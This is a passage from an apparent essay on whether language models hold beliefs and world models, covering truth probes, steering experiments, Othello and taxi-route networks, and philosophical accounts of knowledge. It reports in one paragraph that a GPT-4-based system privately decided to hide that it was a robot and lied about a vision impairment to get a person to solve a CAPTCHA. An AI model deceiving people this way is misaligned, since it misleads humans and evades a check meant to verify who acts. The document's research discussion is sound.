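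In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they scored close to 0 on statements with "not". In the middle layers, they began to classify both kinds correctly.

Poulis and colleagues separated a direction that reverses when a statement contains "not" from one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the stable direction accounted for more in later layers.

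The example with two activations shows why a badly trained probe can work in a later layer. Suppose the association has shrunk to 1 there and the truth signal has grown to 3. The narrow probe's direction is then (2, 6), and "Lyon is not in Spain", at (−1, 3), scores −2 + 18 = 16, which is correctly positive. The choice of layer can't fully explain the failure in 2023, however, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers.

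The truth directions were less reliable on harder statements. On statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a probe trained on statements of the same kind scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Sums with several steps caused similar problems. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original.

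So the standard of uniformity holds fairly well for simple facts in the middle layers and poorly elsewhere. The models may still have beliefs about simple facts. Someone who hears "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has no opinion about it until they have done the calculation, and a small model may not have finished it by the last token. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what their models went on to write, so their results show that the models' internal states correlate with truth, but not whether the models use them.

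### How much the wording gives away

A probe can also succeed because the text of a statement reveals whether it is true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured this for Marks and Tegmark's probes by training classifiers on only the letters and words of each statement, without a language model.

These classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time on statements about which number is larger or smaller. This is possible because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A high probe score on the same statements therefore gives very little information about the model.

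Transfer from one subject to another is much better evidence. When Garg trained the wording-only classifier on the numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, it got 49% right, which is no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 97%. They had covered most of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94.

The result was similar for probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested on negated translations. The probes got between 96% and 99% right, and the wording-only classifier got 50%.

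These comparisons are a serious problem for *Language Without Propositions*. In the larger models, the activations at the end of a simple statement contain information that separates true statements from false ones across unrelated subjects, and the wording alone doesn't explain the separation. Garg didn't test whether the models use this information, and it could reflect what people usually assert rather than what is true.

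### Where a truth direction comes from

Nobody tells a model which statements are true during its first stage of training, so its ability to separate them from false ones is puzzling. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this ability helps with prediction if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

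One test uses an artificial language. Each text names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris; Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices a wrong capital for France should be less confident that Churchill's nationality will be correct.

With a very large number of possible attributes, the average saving from keeping track of this is

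−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits per text.

The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even so, a small network trained on texts of which 99% were true learned to distinguish true texts from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of text, but its activations began to separate true and false texts only after about 7,500. At around the same time, its predictions became less confident after a falsehood.

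Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how a simplified version of the network does this. When it processes "France, Paris", it compares the attribute it predicted with the one in the text. If they match, their contributions partly cancel, which leaves an activation vector of smaller magnitude. The network then rescales every activation vector to a standard magnitude, which makes its next prediction sharper after a match than after a mismatch.

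A real model, Llama-3-8B, shows some sign of the same behaviour. When a factual question followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the model assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower. Pushing its activations in the "true" direction tended to raise that probability again. This is better evidence that the model uses that direction than a test where it labels statements TRUE or FALSE, because here it was only completing a sentence.

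The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary writing is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, pairs of events that annotators had marked as certainly false were about twice as common as chance would predict. But the annotators marked an event as false when the text presented it as not having happened, so a merger would be marked false in an article that correctly reported that two companies did not merge.

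In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. This mechanism would therefore mark a widely repeated mistake as true, and the truth direction would begin as a record of what people assert. It might still amount to belief, because people acquire many beliefs by accepting what they hear. On the propositional account, belief depends on whether the model now treats the statement as true, while the quality of its sources bears on justification.

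Two papers from 2026 help to separate belief from truth and from popular opinion. One of them, *Social Priors* (2026), fitted a truth direction once, on the open model Qwen3-32B, and applied it to 15 models, including versions trained further on texts describing one of four "worlds". In all 12 testable cases, negating a claim from a model's own world moved the claim towards the false end of the direction, while negating claims from the other three worlds moved them towards the true end. The direction therefore seems to follow what a model has learned to accept, as a belief should.

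*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used falsehoods that people believed in a past era. A probe could separate these from falsehoods that people of that era did not believe, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Models can thus represent what a group of people believed separately from what is true. This result does not show how models represent misconceptions that are common today. According to the paper, its truth probe may also respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

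### True, false or unknown

A person who has never heard of a town usually has no belief about which country it is in. Most truth probes can't represent this lack of belief, because they assume every statement falls somewhere between true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to this assumption. They also object to assuming that the signal sits at the last token and that the labels researchers give to statements match what a model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if a model has learned nothing about Bissau, training a probe to label the statement false fits the probe to geography rather than to anything the model believes.

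One probe uses every token in a statement to classify it as true, false or neither. Statements in the third group contain invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The tests covered 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

Older probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, while the new one largely separated them from both. The directions for true and false were nearly independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 if both lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent. So a statement can lose support as true without gaining equal support as false, much as a person can stop believing something without coming to believe the opposite.

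To test whether a model uses the "true" direction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted its activations along that direction just before it completed a statement. They compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. Relative to measurement noise, the extra effect on the correct word was 0.44 for their direction and 0.16 for the direction given by the difference between averages.

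This comes closer to belief than a probe that only separates true from false, because it leaves room for having no opinion and shows some influence on what the model writes. But "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string of letters, so the probe might be detecting strange names instead of missing beliefs. Statements about real but very obscure towns would be a better test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which doesn't rely on invented names, reports a related result that in small models, a single true-false line falls further behind a full probe as the model fails to produce a larger share of the facts.

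### Whether the beliefs hold together

Accuracy on separate statements is a poor measure of how well a belief holds up against the model's other beliefs. In the platypus example from Fierro and colleagues, the problem appeared only when someone compared several answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) look for this kind of weakness in the model's activations. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also represent "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less secure than its belief about Paris.

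The three-way probe identifies the statements that a model believes and those that it at least doesn't reject. For a belief P and another statement x that the model doesn't reject, the model receives the sentence "Given x, P", and a probe estimates how strongly the model supports P. The stability of P is the proportion of such statements x for which this support stays above the level required for belief. If there are 1,000 such statements and support stays above that level for 880 of them, the stability of P is 0.88.

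That was the typical score for beliefs about cities across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about medicines scored 0.71 and beliefs about the meanings of words 0.74. The probability a model gave to a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in the belief's stability, so measuring stability adds information. The exact scores mean little, though, because estimating the same conditional probabilities another way moved them towards 1.

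The probabilities were almost never perfectly coherent. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all the rules of the version of probability theory that Dies and colleagues used. But the violations were mostly small. Changing each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words would typically have removed them. Human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so the models do fairly well by this standard.

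Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired statements that a model believed with similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times while posing as a user who disagreed. On average, the model's support for its answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the difference was typically only one to three percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 combinations.

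This test is the most direct attempt to show that internal marks behave like a system of beliefs, and it gives that idea modest support. However, most pairs of statements in the test are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India, for example, shouldn't change a belief about Oslo. A low score may therefore show that irrelevant text distracts the model, as earlier experiments also found, rather than that the belief conflicts with others it accepts. A high score isn't always good either, because a false belief that survives all the evidence against it would also be very stable.

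### Why a model might still make things up

*Language Without Propositions* says that representing truth is only one step towards avoiding falsehoods, which could explain why models hallucinate even if they can separate true from false. But it also claims that truth cannot constrain what current models write. The steering experiments count against that claim, because changing the truth signal changes the probability of the correct word.

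The experiments suggest several other reasons for false answers. A model may have no information about an obscure town but still name a country for it. It may have to answer before it has finished a calculation. Earlier falsehoods in a conversation may also make another falsehood a better prediction, as they did for Llama-3-8B.

A model can also write something it apparently represents as false. Marks and Tegmark mention a system based on GPT-4 that needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA. It wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the person that it had a vision impairment. Lacking a representation of truth would not explain that answer well.

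### Larger and newer models

The limits of these probes may partly reflect the size of the models. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions carried over between topics better in larger models. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements was reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds shared one direction. Dies and colleagues, however, found no consistent relation between the number of parameters and the stability of beliefs.

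In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, such a direction ranked an ordinary true statement above a false one between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the version. But with a threshold that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, typically just half of the true ones passed. That is accurate enough to compare groups of statements, but not to decide whether a model believes a particular sentence.

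The largest models that Dies and colleagues probed date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Outside researchers need a model's weights to compute the activations that a probe uses, and the companies behind the strongest commercial models don't release those weights. Outsiders can test whether these models' answers are accurate and consistent, but not whether an internal representation of truth influences those answers.

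## Tests of whether language models have internal models of the world

A network could mark "Lyon is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as true without representing Oslo as north of Lyon. On the model-based account, that network would lack the kind of knowledge that matters most, because it has no internal model of Europe. L. A. Paul assumed that language models have no such models, or at least none like ours. To test this assumption, researchers have checked whether they can decode a domain's structure from a network's activations, whether the network uses that structure, and whether that structure stays consistent in unfamiliar situations. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

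### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, some of which may have changed many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D6 or F4, and the network's only task was to predict the next square on the list. It was not given the rules, any board positions or the arrangement of the squares.

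Before training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time, and afterwards 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That network's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% wrong on an untrained network. This comparison matters because a flexible probe might compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that linear probes can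 read the board if they are trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. For example, if the probe read E6 as white, they adjusted the activations until it read E6 as black. They repeated the change at several layers because later layers tended to undo it. The edited board allowed different moves, and they compared these with the network's top choices. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones, against 2.68 without the edit. In another thousand cases, where legal play could never produce the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

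This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because it could not have learned what to do in impossible positions by remembering games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Without labelled examples, the researchers could match the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

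### Maps of space and time

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of models that Meta had trained on ordinary text, represents where places are. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured the probes' accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 on places left out of their training, 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died, and only 0.36 on locations within New York City.

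As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a probe can score well even if the network has no map. Suppose that one activation is 1 for places in France and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for Spain. A probe can predict latitude by computing

46 × (France) + 40 × (Spain).

The probe puts Lyon almost exactly right and Lille about 500 km too far south, which is a small error on the scale of the world. But the probe learned that Spain is south of France from the latitudes the researchers supplied, and nothing in the network represents that relation.

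Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one whole country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had not been trained on the country. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the other countries but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

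Gurnee and Tegmark's "Language Models Represent Space and Time" has better evidence that models use their representations of time than that they use their representations of space. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a single neuron whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held that activation at different values, the model predicted different decades for the same work.

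Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map could be recovered without a language model. He used word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near. Probes on the averaged vectors of the words in a place's name reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on vectors computed from Wikipedia for particular places reached 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the same places. Some clues had little to do with geography. For example, the vectors for the names of eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising" and "centred".

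Most of the score came from getting the country right. Giving every place the average position of its country would score at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. A model can therefore have an R² of 0.9 for the world and still place towns within France very poorly. Llama-2 still located particular places much more precisely than the vectors did, with a median error of about 760 km against 2,450 km. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that Llama-2 lacks a map.

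Word associations can also produce a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two places appear together in text depends mainly on the distance between them. It proves that simple word-vector models trained on such text will arrange places like a map, and finds similar arrangements in larger models. If people mention Lyon and Grenoble together because they are close, an arrangement based on those mentions can be a map of France, though perhaps a less accurate one than a surveyor's.

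However, the shape of an arrangement doesn't determine what it represents, which is Newman's objection again. The same paper reports that models arrange both the months and the hues of the colour wheel in a circle, so a ring of twelve evenly spaced points could stand for either. Similarly, if a network puts Lisbon near Porto, their closeness might represent distance, a shared language or how often people travel between them. Comparing Lisbon with Rio de Janeiro would help to separate these possibilities, since the two cities share a language but are far apart. It would help even more to edit Lisbon's position in the network and see whether the model's answers about flight times changed while its answers about language stayed the same.

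In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) found that one language model represents a few spatial relations in a way that lets them combine consistently. They did not test whether the model could keep track of where things are after someone rearranges them.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

A good test of a city map is whether it still works when a street is closed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random routes. Each network received a starting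 point, a destination and the moves so far, such as north or southwest, and had to predict the next move.

The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their top choices were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

But legal moves can be easy to predict. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all seven moves are legal most of the time, so a program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the board, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

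They therefore devised a stricter test. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going a block north and then a block east, the other by going east and then north. Both can take the same routes from there, so a network with an accurate map should allow the same continuations for both. The true map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

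Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes from the network trained on random walks. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. They then added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

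Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it had given the lowest probability. The chance of a detour was the same at each turn, and the destination always remained reachable. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% with no detours to 66% when the chance of a detour was 1% per turn, and to 6% when it was 10%. The network trained on wanderings did much better, but its share of valid routes still fell to 51% when the chance was 75%.

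They found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games played almost perfectly through forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random games and random routes include many situations that experts avoid, which may be why networks trained on them learn more about the board or the city.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues inferred the map from the routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on wandering routes and found a highly accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from these activations at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

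They tested whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's location by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's typical activations and added those of the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would be correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections. To test whether the network also represents streets, they activated an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersections became more active. For 76.6% of streets, the largest increase was at the intersection the street leads to.

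They traced the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that mostly lie in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. Normally the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to stand out, but after a long drive that is still far from its destination, it weakens and the signal for another intersection can take over. The network then picks a move that would be legal at that other intersection but may be impossible at the taxi's real location. Forced detours often cause this because they make the taxi take the least likely legal move, which nearly always leads away from the destination.

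Beckmann and colleagues then kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection. Success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for allowing the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their diagnosis, but the researchers had to supply the correct location themselves, and more than a quarter of the detoured routes still failed.

They also examined the networks trained on efficient routes, with very different results:

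| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Street connections recovered | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearly shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

So the earlier verdict seems right about two of the three networks. Both represented the direction of the destination, and steering by that direction can work well on familiar routes without an accurate street map.

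The disagreement about the third network is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it accepts all the valid routes and no others. The third network failed by that standard, which doesn't depend on what is inside the network. Beckmann and colleagues ask which part failed, and they have good evidence that it was more often the network's tracking of its position than its map. A network that loses track of its position can fail the test even if its map is accurate.

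A different training method may make such failures less common. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained neural networks to predict several moves ahead instead of one. This tends to make their representations of different routes to the same place more similar, as the test with two taxis requires. On artificial street networks of 100 intersections, the similarity between these representations rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when the neural network predicted four moves instead of one.

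But training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it shortcuts that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training also strengthened a connection from A to D, which was in neither route. They reduced this problem by requiring the predicted future states to match the states the network later reached. That raised the similarity further, to 0.38, and they report it also made routes more reliable on the Manhattan taxi data.

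### Planets without gravity

A model can fit all its training data and still be little help with a new question. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately. Newton explained them by forces, and his laws also apply to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network is more like Kepler's description or Newton's laws.

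"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a network with 109 million parameters that was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces for our solar system. Those few examples should have been enough if the network already represented the quantities in Newton's laws, but its force predictions were poor.

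They also trained it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

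The result shows that the network's predictions don't follow one simple law. It doesn't show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity, because the search always returns some formula. The comparison is a little unfair, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, and the network never received the masses. But that can't explain why three of the five formulas don't include distance, because the data included the planets' positions.

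The network may still have had a very good model of orbits. A network can predict elliptical orbits without representing forces, and training it only to predict positions does little to make it represent them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network lacked a Newtonian model, but not that it lacked any internal model at all. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, treats the reason for the failure as an open question. One clue is an earlier result that Vafa and colleagues cite, in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

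In the 2025 study, the researchers also trained an Othello network further to write out the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that such networks tend to recover only as much of the board as they need to find the legal moves. This can be partly reconciled with the original Othello-GPT results, because a probe that misreads 1.7% of squares gets about one square wrong per board, and one wrong square may make no difference to the legal moves.

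Beckmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in the taxi network, which represents intersections similarly if they have the same legal moves. But the network could also tell nearly all the intersections apart, so a system can group situations by the actions they allow and still have a detailed map. The grouping even helps, because if the network confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, it can still make a legal turn.

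### Why the domino didn't fall

Kepler's ellipses also suggest that someone could predict events correctly without understanding them. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that if having an internal model means tracking objects and predicting how they will change, even an excellent model can fall short of understanding. In their view, finding such a model isn't enough to show that an AI system understands things, but they don't claim that AI systems can't.

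One of their cases comes from Douglas Hofstadter. Thousands of dominoes are arranged so that falling chains carry out a calculation, and each domino pops back up after it falls. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the start and tips the first. If the machine finds a number other than 1 and itself that divides 641, one particular row of dominoes will fall. Hofstadter asks why that row never falls.

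A system that tracked every domino could accurately answer that the first domino in the row stayed up because the one before it did, and so on back to the start. A much better answer is that 641 is prime, which also explains why the row would stay up for 643 and fall for 642.

One reply is that the system's model could represent whether the number is prime as well as the positions of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi object that allowing abstract properties like this would make the idea of a world model less explanatory and harder to refute. But we could test for such a property the way Li and colleagues tested for the board. If we changed the system's representation of 641 from prime to not prime, the system should start to predict that the row will fall. We could also rearrange the dominoes so that they test for primes by another method, and see whether the system could predict the outcome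 without working through every fall.

Their argument therefore works better as a warning about which models researchers look for than as an objection to models in general. It also concerns understanding more than knowledge, since someone who has watched the machine run can know that the row stayed up without understanding why.

### From small networks to large ones

Small networks make good test cases because researchers know the true board or street map and can inspect everything the network computes. Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict the next item in a list can be enough to produce an internal model that the network uses, but the taxi networks trained on efficient routes made excellent predictions without developing one. We can't infer from these results how often a language model trained on ordinary text will develop an accurate model of a given subject, because Othello-GPT was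 trained only on Othello moves, whereas ordinary text covers a vast range of subjects and contains many mistakes.

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, is more confident. He argues that language models are a special case of world models, citing Othello-GPT and the maps in Llama-2 as evidence. But his conclusion rests partly on definition, because he treats the text so far as the state of the world and adding a word as an action. By that definition every language model has a world model, even one that places Lyon in Spain, so the definition doesn't help us find out whether any language model represents the world accurately.

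Larger models seem to do better on some measures. For locations in New York City, R² rose from 0.22 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.36 in the largest. But Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower taxi network, with fewer activations at each layer, succeeded in 77.5% of detour tests, compared with 63.1% for the larger one. The narrower network's map was no better overall, but it lost track of its location about a third as often.

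Vafa and colleagues tested several larger language models directly, using puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled who sat where. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible. It should have accepted the same further statements after each set, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. This suggests that it was not consistently working from the set of possible plans, though it might have done better if it had written out its reasoning.

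Sofroniew and colleagues could tell from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 which emotion a character in a story was feeling, even though the stories never named the emotion. Barenholtz could not obtain the same stories, but on similar ones, simple word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. So reading the emotion from the activations is weak evidence that the model represents emotions as such. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that changing these activations changed how the model behaved, which word vectors can't explain.

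Tests like the one with two taxis need only a system's outputs and the probabilities it assigns to them, so outsiders can sometimes apply them to today's much stronger commercial systems. But if such a system failed, they couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it had a bad map or had lost track of its position on an accurate one, as with the Manhattan network.

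## How the accounts judge the same AI systems

On some accounts, whether a system knew an answer it got wrong depends on why it got it wrong, and someone who can see only its answers may not learn why. The accounts agree about some systems and disagree about others, as five cases show: a chatbot that answers a question correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others, an enormous lookup table of correct answers, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude, and a Claude model that discounted evidence that its surroundings were real.

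| Case | Propositional account | Model-based account | Ability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that changes its answer with the wording | Doesn't know | Depends on whether its map is wrong or it fails to use a good one | Knows at most how to answer certain wordings |
| Lookup table | Doesn't know, unless giving the right answers is enough for belief | Doesn't know | Knows if success is enough, but not if the method matters |
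| Hurricane model | Doubtful, because it may not believe anything | Probably knows how storms move | Knows how to forecast storms |
| Riemann hypothesis | People who rely on the checks know it is true; Claude does only if it has beliefs | Unclear | The mathematician, Claude and the checker have the ability together |
| Model that discounted the evidence | Probably didn't know, though it had good evidence | Probably didn't know | Could tell when asked, but didn't use that ability |

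### A changeable chatbot and a perfect table

Suppose a chatbot says the Luxembourg Garden is on the left bank when asked "Which bank is the garden on?" but on the right bank when asked "Which side of the Seine is it on?" On the propositional account, both questions concern the same proposition, and a system that believed it and understood both questions would answer both correctly. Even if the chatbot believes the proposition only while answering the first question, its answer isn't safe, because a trivial change of wording would have made it false.

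On the model-based account, the judgment depends on why the chatbot failed. It may have no stable representation of where the garden is, or it may have a good map that the second wording doesn't bring into use, much as the taxi network lost track of its position on an accurate map of Manhattan. On the ability account, the cause doesn't matter. The chatbot can answer one wording reliably, but people ask about gardens in many ways, so it lacks the ability they care about.

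The lookup table gives the right answer however the question is worded. A defender of the propositional account can reply that the table doesn't accept its answers, just as an encyclopaedia doesn't accept its articles. But philosophers can't give this reply if they think that believing something is just being disposed to respond in the right ways, because the table has all the right dispositions to answer.

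The model-based account gives the clearest reason to deny that the table knows anything. If someone changes the entry for "Where is the garden?" to "Kyoto", the table will still give correct directions to the garden from Notre-Dame, because no entry depends on any other. On an ability account based only on success, the table still has knowledge, but that verdict seems less plausible when the facts change. If the garden closes its north gate, someone has to find out and correct every affected entry.

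### A forecaster without sentences

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a hurricane model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. The model starts from the weather around the globe, predicts how it will change, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The developers now run 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm tracks in the 2026 season beat the official ones by up to 30%, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

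This system is a good case for the model-based account. It contains numbers that stand for the state of the atmosphere, and its calculations parallel the way the weather develops. It can also keep predicting without new data, so it meets Piccinini's requirement that a representation work without signals from its target. But good predictions don't show that it represents the forces at work, as the network trained on planetary orbits made clear. DeepMind says nobody fully understands how the model can be so accurate when its data are 100 times coarser than those of traditional models.

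On the propositional account, which propositions the hurricane model accepts matters more than its lack of sentences. Its predicted position for a storm three days ahead is typically wrong by around 100 km, so the proposition that the storm will be at exactly that point is nearly always false. Nobody can know a false proposition, so the model nearly always fails to know this one.

A forecaster can replace the prediction with a claim that is more likely to be true, such as that the storm will pass within 200 km of the point. If 300 of the 1,000 scenarios bring hurricane winds to an island, the forecaster can conclude that the chance of such winds is about 30%. The forecaster may know these things. Whether the hurricane model knows them depends on whether producing the scenarios counts as accepting what they imply. The ability account avoids this difficulty because the system forecasts new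 storms reliably, although it can do little else.

### Who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude, the company's AI model, with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

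The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

On the propositional account, Alpöge therefore knows that the hypothesis is true, and so does anyone else who believes it because of these checks. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians still lack a reason to believe the hypothesis without relying on anyone's word. A traditional proof gives them such a reason, because in principle they can follow it themselves.

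Running a checker yourself, however, is more like using a reliable instrument than taking someone's word. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running the checks himself on his university's computers. The checks could not give him an understanding of why the theorem is true. He has drafted a 265-page guide to help people study the proof, but the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

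AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. That condition is reasonable for a prize, but it is no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

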